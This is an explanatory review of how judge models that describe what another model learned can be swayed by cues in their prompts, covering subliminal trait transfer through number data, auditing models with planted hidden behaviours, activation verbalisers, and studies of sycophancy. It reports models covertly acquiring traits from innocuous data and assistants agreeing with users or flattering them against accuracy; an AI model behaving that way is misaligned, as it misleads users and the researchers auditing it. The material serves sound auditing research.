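# Expectation and priming bias in judge models asked what another model has learned

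## How one model is asked to say what another has learned

A judge model here is a language model asked what another model has learned in training. Expectation bias is its tendency to report what its prompt led it to expect. The bias usually comes from priming, in which a name, label or stated hypothesis in the prompt makes one answer more likely than the others, regardless of the evidence.

Training changes models in ways that nobody planned, and people can't see those changes by looking at the weights. A researcher who suspects such a change will often give several thousand of the model's answers to a second model and ask what is odd about them. A *judge model* is any language model used this way, whether it describes, classifies or scores the evidence. The *studied model* is the one whose training effects the researcher wants to discover, and the *suspected trait* is the preference or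 behaviour that the researcher believes it has acquired.

### Subliminal learning

Some of the best test cases come from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use the standard procedure. A teacher model gets a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before every conversation) that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers. The experimenters discard badly formatted replies and use the rest to fine-tune a student, usually a second copy of the same base model. They then ask the student for its favourite animal. If the transfer has worked, the student answers "owl" more often than it did before, and "love" in this literature means little more than that shift.

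Nothing in the numbers is about owls. The trait is in them all the same, as a slight tilt in which numbers the teacher produced, and Hu and colleagues show why in a short derivation. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's real system prompt and $s$ any candidate. The base model's average loss on the teacher's replies, with $s$ in place, is

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\,D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

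where $x$ runs over the number questions. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the teacher's replies are in themselves, and it doesn't depend on $s$. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the replies that $s$ would produce lie from the teacher's, and it is zero only where the two agree. So the real prompt fits the data best and, under mild conditions on the weights, no other prompt fits equally well. The gap is visible in practice: averaged over four animals, the loss was 0.410 with the real prompt in place and 0.516 with the model's default one.

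But using that gap requires the model's own probability for every number in the data, which someone who only reads the numbers doesn't have. The signal is also sparse, and no reader would guess the trait from it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work which found that the transfer depends on a few rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and that in one model, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087".

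Language models do no better than people would at identifying the animal from the number data. Hu and colleagues showed GPT-5.4-mini samples of the data and had it propose, over many rounds, system prompts that would fit them. It named the animal in 0 of 20 runs, and its best attempt on the owl data was an instruction to be helpful and concise. When they told the teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7, a rule that anyone can spot in the replies, the same procedure found the rule in 5 of 5 runs. Writing a prompt that fits the data is not quite the same task as naming a preference, but Cloud and colleagues had already found that models can't infer the animal by inspecting the data. If a judge sees only the raw numbers and still answers "owls", it almost certainly got that answer from somewhere else, and its prompt is the first thing to check.

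### How general the effect is

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, call the effect a general phenomenon. They transmitted animal preferences through eight more kinds of data, including lists of minerals and first names, worked answers to reasoning questions, and news summaries. Transmission was uneven even within one kind of data. In the news summaries, a preference for whales came through at close to 100%, but a preference for giraffes didn't come through at all.

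Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tie subliminal learning instead to a fine-tuning method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a setting called the rank. As they raised the rank, transmission rose and then fell, with cat preferences peaking at rank 8 and owl preferences at rank 64. Under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, transmission disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt. One set of students, trained at rank 32 on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with the default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt and in 12.9% without it, against a baseline of 8.9%.

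These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. Egan and colleagues varied the data but used a single base model and rank-8 LoRA throughout, so their eight tasks don't show whether the effect needs LoRA. Nief and colleagues used only number sequences and varied the training. "LoRA artifact" is probably too narrow, though, because Hu and colleagues got a stronger effect than the standard recipe gives without LoRA, by training only the student's embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Transmission does seem to depend heavily on how the student learns. Hu and colleagues could recover the teacher's trait even from data that left their Llama students almost unchanged.

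A student model may not acquire its teacher's preference for owls, and a judge that reports nothing unusual about that student is then right. Someone testing the judge could mistake this correct answer for a failure.

### From evidence to description

A researcher who doesn't yet know whether such a student has a preference for owls needs a *control model* to compare it with, which is a similar model trained without the trait. Egan and colleagues use a student of a teacher with a neutral system prompt as their control.

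The first step is to collect evidence from both models. The simplest kind is their answers to questions. Nief and colleagues asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each, which gave 5,000 answers per student. A second kind is a recovered prompt. Hu and colleagues obtain one with SALVE, which searches for readable system prompts that fit the training data. The third kind is the student's internal activations.

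A *cue* is anything in the judge's prompt, apart from the evidence, that suggests an answer. The choice of questions can introduce cues. If all fifty questions are about favourite animals and the judge sees them with the answers, it can infer that the suspected trait concerns animals, regardless of how the student was trained.

Next comes the *describer*, a judge model that puts into words what the studied model seems to have learned. For the owl student, a neutral describer prompt might run:

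> Here are 200 answers that a language model gave to short questions. Describe any preference or habit that sets this model apart from an ordinary assistant. If you find none, write "none".

And here is one that names owls:

> Here are 200 answers that a language model gave to short questions. We believe that training has given this model a love of owls. Describe any preference or habit that sets this model apart from an ordinary assistant. If you find none, write "none".

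The prompts differ by one sentence. If the describer reports owls more often under the second, over many runs on the same 200 answers, the added sentence is responsible, and the size of that change is the *cue effect*. (Not all of it need be error, since a true hint is also information.)

The describer's prompt can contain the most cues. Besides naming the trait, it can list candidates, state a hypothesis, or identify which of two models went through the training. Prompts in actual use tend to fall somewhere between the two above. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an investigator model question them. The investigator isn't told what the behaviour is, but it is told that "there IS a specific quirk" in the model. This is true of all 56 models. It would be false of a control model, but would still push the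 investigator to report a quirk. The describer prompt of Hu and colleagues is milder, but it still asks for five predictions of what fine-tuning has most likely instilled and doesn't allow the answer "none".

### Describers that read activations

A *verbaliser* is a describer that reads the studied model's internal activations instead of its text. Activations are the long vectors of numbers that a model computes at every layer for every token it processes. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run the studied model on some text, copy out its activations from one layer, and write a prompt for the verbaliser that contains a row of placeholder tokens and a question in plain English. While the verbaliser processes that prompt, they add one copied vector $v$ to its own activation $h$ at each placeholder, near the bottom of the network:

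$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the activation already there, so vectors from different sources have comparable strength. The verbaliser then answers in text. It can interpret the added vectors because it was trained earlier on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a model's system prompt, classified texts from their activations, and predicted the words before or after a passage. To find out what fine-tuning changed, the researcher can feed in the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same text. In one test, the verbaliser could identify that a model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although the activations came from innocuous text.

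Some verbalisers need no training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained verbaliser with Patchscopes, a method that inserts the activations into an ordinary copy of the model. Both are prompted with a question, which can carry a cue just as a text describer's instructions can. "What animal does this model prefer?" reveals that the preference is for an animal, and "Does this model love owls?" also names the animal. Wording matters even when the question isn't leading, so Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each of their secret-keeping tests, chose the better one using separate validation prompts, and reported the results for that one.

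Access to the studied model's activations may not make a verbaliser harder to mislead. Li and colleagues asked for facts such as a country's currency, and a plain language model that saw only the input text did as well as the trained verbaliser (an average of 0.64 for both with Llama, and 0.68 against 0.61 with Ministral). When the verbaliser had knowledge that the studied model lacked, it tended to answer from that knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that a verbaliser can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. None of this work concerned cues about a suspected trait, so for the owl student it is only a warning. A correct "owls" from a verbaliser might come from the activations, the text reconstructed from them, the verbaliser's own assumptions about models and animals, or the question.

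### Matching and counting

A *matcher* is a judge model that decides whether the describer's description, such as "this model brings up owls whenever it can", agrees with the true trait. The matcher's prompt has to include the true trait for comparison, but it does not need to include a label showing whether the description came from the owl student or the control. Including that label gives the matcher a cue that could bias its decision.

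Instructions about strictness also affect the verdict. Hu and colleagues give their matcher rules for "charitable grading", under which a prediction passes if it would have helped someone to recognise the behaviour. The matcher in AuditBench works under nearly the opposite rule, that "vague or general observations are not sufficient". When Hu and colleagues ran an older prompt-recovery method on the owl data, it returned a prompt full of admiration for "Bumblebee like birds", which a charitable matcher might well accept as a match for owls but a strict one would not.

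Searching the text for the word "owl" avoids the matcher's bias but introduces other errors. Nief and colleagues note that students of wolf-loving teachers often name the wolverine as their favourite animal. A search for "wolf" misses these answers.

The answer key may be inaccurate. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that *hated* cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. For owls, the teacher's sentiment did matter. Students named the owl as their favourite in 9% of answers if the teacher loved owls and in 0% if it hated them. So "loves owls" is a defensible key for this example, but for cats, a describer that wrote "preoccupied with cats" would have been closer to what the training transmits than a key of "loves cats" or "hates cats".

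The experimenter then runs the describer and matcher many times on each model and compares the share of matches for the studied model with the share for the control. The number of guesses allowed affects these shares, because a describer that may list ten behaviours, as in AuditBench, has more chances of a lucky match than one that may list five. The choice of judge also matters. Hu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as both describer and matcher, so any expectation built into that model was present in both steps.

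The control condition for SALVE shows why the comparison is necessary. When SALVE ran on randomly chosen preference data with no planted trait, the prompts it recovered scored zero for both sycophancy and misalignment in every case but one. In that case SALVE returned an empty string, so the describer received only its instructions, but it still produced a list that the matcher accepted as sycophancy in 4 of 10 runs.

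## When a hint is information and when it is bias

A researcher who tells the describer about the owls isn't obviously doing anything wrong. Suppose she trained the student herself on an owl-loving teacher's numbers, and knows that the recipe usually works. A describer that isn't told this has less to go on than she does. Philosophers have a rule against throwing information away like that, the principle of total evidence: an inference should rest on all the relevant evidence available. Bayes' rule then fixes how to combine it. With $T$ for "the model has the trait" and $E$ for its answers,

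$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(\text{not }T\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid \text{not }T)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)}$$

The last factor, the prior odds, is how strongly she suspected the trait before looking. The factor before it, the likelihood ratio, is how much better the trait explains the answers than its absence does. If her prior odds are 4 to 1 and an owl-loving model is twice as likely to give these answers as a model without the trait, the odds become 8 to 1. A judge that ignored a well-founded suspicion would arrive at 2 to 1 and, on average, make more mistakes.

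Language models do use hints in roughly this way. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a claim in favour of a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and four frontier models followed it more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. Claude Opus 5 resisted hints more than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it also resisted correct ones. When half of the suggested answers were right and half wrong, Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. For suggestions from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. These were exam questions, not judgments about trained models, but a judge that uses a good hint is likewise doing what we normally want.

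### The double count

The defence fails when the researcher treats the verdict as a second opinion. She consults the describer to learn what the answers add to her suspicion, but its verdict already includes that suspicion. The describer starts from her odds of 4 to 1 for owls, finds that the answers favour owls by 2 to 1, arrives at 8 to 1 and reports owls. If she takes that 8 to 1 as the strength of the evidence alone and combines it with her own 4 to 1, she counts her suspicion twice and gets 32 to 1 instead of the correct 8 to 1.

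The error is worse when the answers are evidence against owls. Suppose they are half as likely to come from an owl-loving model as from an ordinary one. The describer lowers its odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1 and still reports owls. The researcher then multiplies the describer's odds by her own prior odds of 4 to 1 and gets 8 to 1. Her odds have doubled, when the answers should have halved them to 2 to 1.

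Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether a fingerprint examiner should know that DNA has already implicated the suspect. Knowing will probably make her right more often, and some examiners want to know for that reason. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, accept that the knowledge can make her more reliable but conclude that she shouldn't have it, because the court will hear the DNA result anyway and will count it twice if it has also shaped the fingerprint report. They quote Jeff Kukucka's remark that an untrained person could reach a respectable accuracy by repeating whatever the DNA suggested, but nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert.

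It is less certain how much harm this does in real trials. *A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis* (Cuellar, Mauro and Luby, 2021) models how one examiner's bias can spread through the legal system, but Sikorski and Gebharter note that nobody has tested the effect on actual verdicts and that such a test may be impossible.

In principle, a reader who knows that the judge started from odds of 4 to 1 can divide 8 by 4 to recover the likelihood ratio of 2. If she only wants a best guess, she can take the 8 to 1 as final. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a related proposal that human experts report only likelihood ratios and leave the priors to the court.

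Neither repair works well for a judge model. A describer writes "this model loves owls" rather than giving odds such as 8 to 1, so there is no number to divide. Models also don't take a stated prior at face value. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open-weight models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. For an ideal observer, going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of "AI" by 16. The base models shifted much less than that. After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, five of six shifted more, by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount in log-odds. At the upper end, this multiplies the odds by over 50,000 instead of 16, although these models also gave more extreme log-odds in general. Stating the human share first nearly halved the shift in one of them. A reader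 therefore doesn't know how much to correct for a hint.

### Defining the cue effect

What a researcher can measure is how far the hint moved the verdict. For a trait $t$ and fixed evidence $E$, the cue effect is

$$P(\text{verdict names } t \mid E,\ \text{cue for } t)-P(\text{verdict names } t \mid E,\ \text{no cue})$$

Both probabilities are rates over repeated runs. If a describer, given the same 200 answers each time, names owls in 20 of 100 runs without the cue and in 60 of 100 with it, the cue effect is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. A later section covers how to design experiments that estimate this effect well.

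The closest published work is *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), which studies judges that rank summaries. The paper calls a judge cue-invariant if its ranking has the same distribution whatever labels accompany the texts, which corresponds to a cue effect of zero for every cue. The paper also requires the judge's explanation to stay the same, which the cue effect doesn't measure. A describer could name owls in both conditions but cite different answers in support, and its cue effect would still be zero.

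The cue effect is a difference between two rates, so it also has a ceiling. If a describer names owls in 95% of runs without a cue, adding one can raise that rate by at most 5 points, however suggestible the describer is. A cue has the most room to raise the rate when the evidence is weak or ambiguous.

### Seeing better, or saying yes more readily

A positive cue effect could mean that the hint helped the judge recognise owl-lovers, or that the judge now answers "owls" on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities.

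Suppose that everything the judge notices about a model boils down to one number, its apparent owlishness. Among control models this number varies around 0, and among owl students around 1, in both cases with a standard deviation of 1. The judge reports owls whenever the number exceeds a threshold. The hit rate $H$ is the share of owl students that it reports, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of control models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, with $z$ the inverse of the normal distribution function:

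$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two groups, here 1. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means a judge that says yes easily. Here are two ways in which a cue could raise the hit rate by the same amount:

| Condition | $d'$ | Threshold | Hits | False alarms |
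|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Cue lowers the threshold | 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Cue improves discrimination | 1.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 31% |

In a study that judges only trained models, the detection rate rises from 69% to 84% in both cases, so the hint appears to help. Researchers need control models to see that, with the lower threshold, the judge now wrongly flags half of the controls. A few controls are not enough if accuracy is the headline figure. With nine owl students for every control, lowering the threshold raises accuracy from 69% to 81%, but with equal numbers accuracy falls to 67%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) makes the same point about a model that assesses building damage, noting that when a benchmark has many severe cases, a laxer criterion can raise accuracy while discrimination stays constant or gets worse. AuditBench is entirely one-sided, since all 56 of its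 models have a hidden behaviour.

The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a judge ranks a random owl student above a random control, won't show the shift either. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models with identical areas can have very different criteria.

The same model shows a drawback of the Bayesian defence, which is that a judge can become more accurate while its "owls" verdicts become much weaker evidence. An ideal judge that accepts the 4 to 1 suspicion should lower its threshold to about −0.89. It then labels 97% of owl students and 81% of controls "owls". If four in five models really are owl students, its accuracy rises from 69% to 81%, though answering "owls" every time would score 80%. But an "owls" verdict is now only 1.2 times as likely for an owl student as for a control, down from 2.2 times. The judge's rare "no" verdicts become stronger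 evidence, at about 6 to 1 against the trait.

In people, real cues mostly move the threshold rather than discrimination. Bang and Rahnev (2017), in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, had subjects judge the orientation of striped patches, with a cue either before or after the patches appeared. The later cue shifted the threshold more than the earlier one did, even though it couldn't change what subjects had seen, and sensitivity didn't differ. The question is still open, because *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure* reports effects on perception itself that emerge with practice.

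Laubrock's models behaved much like Bang and Rahnev's subjects. Raising the stated share of AI texts moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons; in the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. In the 14 comparisons where answers varied freely, the criterion shifted reliably every time and the sensitivity shifted reliably in 3. This is good evidence about models that classify text when given a base rate, but applying it to a describer told that a model loves owls is an extrapolation. Free text complicates the extrapolation because the researcher first has to reduce each description to a yes or no on owls, and a cue that makes "owls" easier to say may make other traits harder to report.

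### Other biases of judge models

Expectation bias is easy to confuse with better-known faults that don't need a prompt suggesting an answer. A judge with position bias favours the option in a certain position, one with length bias favours longer answers, and one with self-preference favours text that it or a related model wrote. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges preferred responses labelled as human to those labelled as a language model's. This differs from self-preference, which appears in comparisons without labels.

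An informative hint and a bias can still affect verdicts in similar ways. In Laubrock's experiments, changing the order of the two answer options mainly shifted the criterion, as stating the share did. The average shift was 0.78 for the order and 1.19 for the stated share. One base model called 89% of the chat messages AI-written under one order and none under the other. An experimenter who adds a cue and reorders the options at the same time can't tell which change affected the verdict.

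### A cue that happens to be true

In the earlier example, the describer went from 20 to 60 mentions of owls in 100 runs. If the student really does love owls, all 40 extra verdicts are correct, and some measures would detect no bias. The Bias Sensitivity Rate in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), for example, counts only correct verdicts that turn wrong, so it excludes wrong verdicts that a true cue turns right.

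The cue effect rightly counts all 40. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on the outcome, because the judge has no access to the truth. One error can also cancel another. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated probabilities with those Bayes' rule gives from the models' own estimates. When a model had moved too little on the evidence, adding the user's opinion usually brought it closer to the Bayesian answer, which they describe as being right for the wrong reason.

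*Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, from the National Commission on Forensic Science, gives a more precise test. Information is relevant to an examiner's task if it helps to assess $P(E\mid T)$ or $P(E\mid\text{not }T)$, the probabilities of the evidence $E$ if the proposition $T$ is true and if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the ratio of the two. A suspect's confession makes it more likely that the print is his, but it doesn't change how similar the prints should look if it is his or if it isn't. Telling a judge "We believe this model loves owls" likewise raises the prior without changing the likelihood ratio.

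A true cue may do more than lower the describer's threshold for mentioning owls. It may also help the describer connect scattered remarks about night hunting and silent flight. That would improve discrimination, but the cue's effect on descriptions of the owl student alone can't distinguish this improvement from a lowered threshold. Testing the same cue on the control model can help distinguish them. If mentions of owls rise just as much there, the hint wasn't helping the describer read the evidence.

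### A cue that tells the judge where to look

The Commission allows a fingerprint examiner to know what surface a print came from, because a curved surface distorts prints and changes what a match should look like. Perception researchers make a similar distinction between attending to a place and expecting a feature. *Attentional gain is modulated by probabilistic feature expectations* draws on a framework in which expectations about what is there should shift the criterion for reporting it, while apparent effects on sensitivity may come from attention.

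Telling the describer to "read the answers to questions 31 to 40 with particular care" is a hint of this sort. It names no trait, so under the definition it isn't a cue for owls, even if the describer then mentions owls more often. If the hint helps, it should produce more hits without more false alarms.

Few real hints are purely information or purely bias. A patient's clinical history, for example, tells a radiologist both where to look and what to expect there. According to a Radiology Business report on a review by Yapp and colleagues, most of the studies found better performance with the history, but more recent analyses, which accounted for location and multiple abnormalities, found higher sensitivity, lower specificity and no significant overall change. The more recent pattern looks more like a lower threshold for reporting abnormalities than a better ability to detect them.

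The hint "Look at the answers about animals" also directs the judge to evidence while revealing that the trait concerns animals. Even question numbers alone are unbiased only if the researcher chose them before seeing any answers. If she picked questions 31 to 40 because owls appeared in those answers, her suspicion has shaped which evidence the judge sees, and the prompt won't show this.

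## Leading questions and the pull to agree or refuse

A judge's question can be a cue even when the rest of its prompt contains none. A researcher who shows a describer the owl student's 200 answers could ask any of these:

- "What has changed in this model?"
- "Does this model love owls, or does it treat them like any other animal?"
- "Does this model love owls?"
- "How strong is this model's love of owls?"

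The open question is the safest against false reports of owls because it doesn't mention them, although, like AuditBench's prompt, it implies that there is something to find. But it can also miss a real preference, since a describer can give an accurate answer that covers only tone and formatting and never mentions owls.

The two-sided question mentions owls but also offers an alternative. The judge has to pick one even if the evidence supports neither, so its answer may only reflect a default. The order of the options can also decide the answer, as it did for one of Laubrock's base models.

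A yes/no question names only one possibility. The judge may agree with whatever the question suggests, or it may have a habit of answering "yes" or "no" to anything. If a researcher asks both "Does this model like owls?" and "Is this model indifferent to owls?", a judge that says "yes" to both has contradicted itself. If the contradiction disappears when the researcher replaces "yes" and "no" with letters, it came from a habit of choosing one of those words.

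Asking how strong another model's love of owls is presupposes that the model loves owls. The judge can deny this only by rejecting the question, and it can't do that if it must answer with a number from 1 to 10. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) distinguish accepting a false assumption in a question from giving in to social pressure, since a model may simply be reasoning from that assumption.

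### Sycophancy and preference training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the asker appears to believe, even when this makes its answer less accurate. An early study, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), found that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models increased with model size and with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The models also agreed with false sums that the user endorsed, although they could identify the sums as wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

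The usual explanation for models' tendency to agree is preference training. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model will learn to favor agreement. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in a preference dataset published by Anthropic. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), they found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

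A little mathematics shows how a slight preference can grow. In the standard idealisation, training turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the learned reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. Let $A$ measure how far a reply agrees with the user. As the penalty gets weaker, average agreement changes at the rate

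$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(A,r)$$

Agreement keeps rising as long as more agreeable replies tend to score higher, even if nobody wanted an agreeable model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops an account of this kind because earlier work had left it unclear whether the reward, the optimisation method or their combination was responsible. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites that account but goes further, claiming that no amount of preference data can fix the problem. That claim seems too strong, since *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also proposes a change to training meant to stop agreement from rising.

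### How judgments change with the asker's opinion

Most sycophancy research concerns assistants talking to users, but some experiments come closer to judging. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models evaluated the same conduct, described as either the user's or a third party's. They were gentler when it was the user's, and gentler still when they had information that the user had been feeling sad. Often they stopped evaluating the user's view rather than endorsing it. If this carries over to describers, one that tends to avoid contradicting a researcher might write a vague report instead of confirming her suspicion, and a lenient matcher could accept it.

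Kim and colleagues tested how nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, judge documents. The models chose a category from the same four options each time, but the question named the right category, a wrong one or no category. In one example, a customer wants to sue a chain whose local shop has closed. The right category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". The models were right in 55–62% of cases when the question named no category, 70–90% when it named the right one and 48–62% when it named a wrong one.

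The last range understates the harm because it averages over different ways of introducing the wrong category. When the question named the wrong category without arguing for it, accuracy ranged from 27.5% for Mistral 7B to 61.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. When the question named no category but came with a reason that pointed to the wrong one, accuracy was 67–85%. Leading questions therefore lowered accuracy more than misleading arguments did. Within each family, wrong suggestions affected the larger models less. *DeFrame* (2026) also found that framing effects tend to shrink with model size, although their direction depended on the task. Classifying a text is a good stand-in for judging a model's answers, but none of Kim and colleagues' questions asked "how strong", so their study doesn't test the presupposing question about owls.

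Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, removed the evidence to isolate the effect of the asker's words. He asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow, and counted how often they said "yes" to each option. Stating a preference ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

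Asking for confirmation with "Luna is the better choice, right?" drew slightly more agreement from older models than asking "Is Luna the better choice?", and less from newer ones. Agreement rose 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Agreement from GPT-5.6 Luna also fell 28 points with "right?" but rose 48 when the user stated the preference first. The less confident "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 models, by 27 points on average. Parikh concludes that the newer models respond to the form of the request rather than to the user's wish for a particular answer.

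A current judge might therefore resist "This model loves owls, right?" and still follow "We believe this model loves owls. Does it?" A researcher who tests only the first wording would call the judge unbiased. This prediction extrapolates from questions of taste, where the prompt gives no reason to choose either option. A judge given 200 relevant answers might be swayed much less.

Parikh's experiment also compared checkpoints that four open model families publish after each stage of training. In all four, later training made models agree more with a stated preference. The sharpest rise came in OLMo 3.1 32B, from 19 points to 42, at the stage that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. But the effect was already present before that stage, so preference training can't be the whole cause.

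Pressing a judge that has already answered is another way to lead it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), 13 assistants discussed contested topics with simulated users who held an opinion. Over the conversation, the share of verdicts matching the user's side rose from 22% to 71% under direct questioning and from 41% to 78% under indirect questioning. These were debates about opinions, but the results are a reason to be suspicious of a describer that reports the owls only after being asked "Are you sure there's nothing about animals?"

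### Do models lean towards "no"?

People answering surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias and estimate it at around 10%. If language models had the same bias, yes/no questions would produce too many reports of owls. Braun (2025) tested language models for it in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* and reported that they lean towards "no" instead.

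He used 7,595 questions about legal texts, from seven English tasks, one German and one Polish. Each had two possible answers, and he asked each in five ways:

- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", with the options "Valid" and "Void".
- Yes/no: "Is this clause valid?"
- Agreement: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Negated agreement: "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagreement: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

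Under the first four wordings, "Valid" or "yes" accepts the suggested label (though a "yes" to "Don't you agree?" is ambiguous). Under the last, "no" accepts it. If models simply liked to agree, they would accept the label more often once the question suggested it. In English, they accepted it less often. This table, worked out from Braun's counts, gives the share of English answers that *rejected* the label:

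| Model | Neutral | Yes/no | Agree | Don't you agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 25% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 51% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 20% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 58% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 53% | 57% |

Braun concludes that the models favor the word "no" whatever it means, rather than being reluctant to agree. His main argument is that, by his count, "no" also became more frequent for four of the five models under the disagreement wording, where "no" accepts the label.

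That argument fails because the increase comes from comparing "no" answers to the disagreement question, which accept the label, with neutral answers that reject it. Llama 3.1 8B accepted the label in 86% of its neutral answers, so if it were perfectly consistent, it would have said "no" to the disagreement question 86% of the time. It said "no" 41% of the time. All five models said "no" to that question less often than they accepted the label in their neutral answers. The English data do show that every rewording made every model reject the label more often.

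Even that is partly a correction, because the label was true of about half the English items, and three of the models had accepted it in 80–88% of cases under the neutral wording. That wording always listed the label first, so the models may have been choosing the first option too often. Changing from the neutral to the yes/no wording raised GPT-4o's accuracy across the English tasks from 68% to 81%.

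Under the yes/no wording, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma still answered "yes" too often. Mistral, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o answered "no" too often, but most of their wrong "no" answers came from a single task, deciding whether a clause caps liability. Without that task, their errors are nearly balanced. GPT-4o, for example, wrongly answered "no" 123 times and "yes" 102 times.

Braun found no consistent pattern outside English. In German, the yes/no wording more than doubled Llama 3.1 8B's rejections and cut GPT-4o's by 24%. In Polish, Llama 3.1 8B's rejections fell by 29%, while Gemma's rose to more than six times their level under the neutral wording. He also tested only one prompt for each wording and task. Parikh adds that Braun suggested the same one of the two labels every time, so the design can't distinguish a preference for a word from a reluctance to agree.

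Kim and colleagues did suggest both right and wrong labels, in plain and negated forms, and mostly found the opposite lean, toward "yes". Their benchmark includes the hearsay task and Llama 3.1 8B, both of which Braun also used. That model correctly answered every question whose answer was "yes" for 19.2% of the texts, but correctly answered every "no" question for only 0.3%. Most of the other models also did better when "yes" was correct, though the two Phi models were partial exceptions. The negated questions may account for some of this lean, because they ended in "correct?" and so also asked for confirmation.

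The direction of a judge's bias depends on the model, the task and the wording. Judges don't always confirm what the question suggests, but a general lean towards "no" isn't established either. *SWAY* (2026) reports a sycophancy score of −0.081 for Claude Haiku, meaning that the model leaned slightly against the user. If a researcher pools several judges, opposite leanings can cancel, so the average cue effect can be near zero even when most of the judges are biased.

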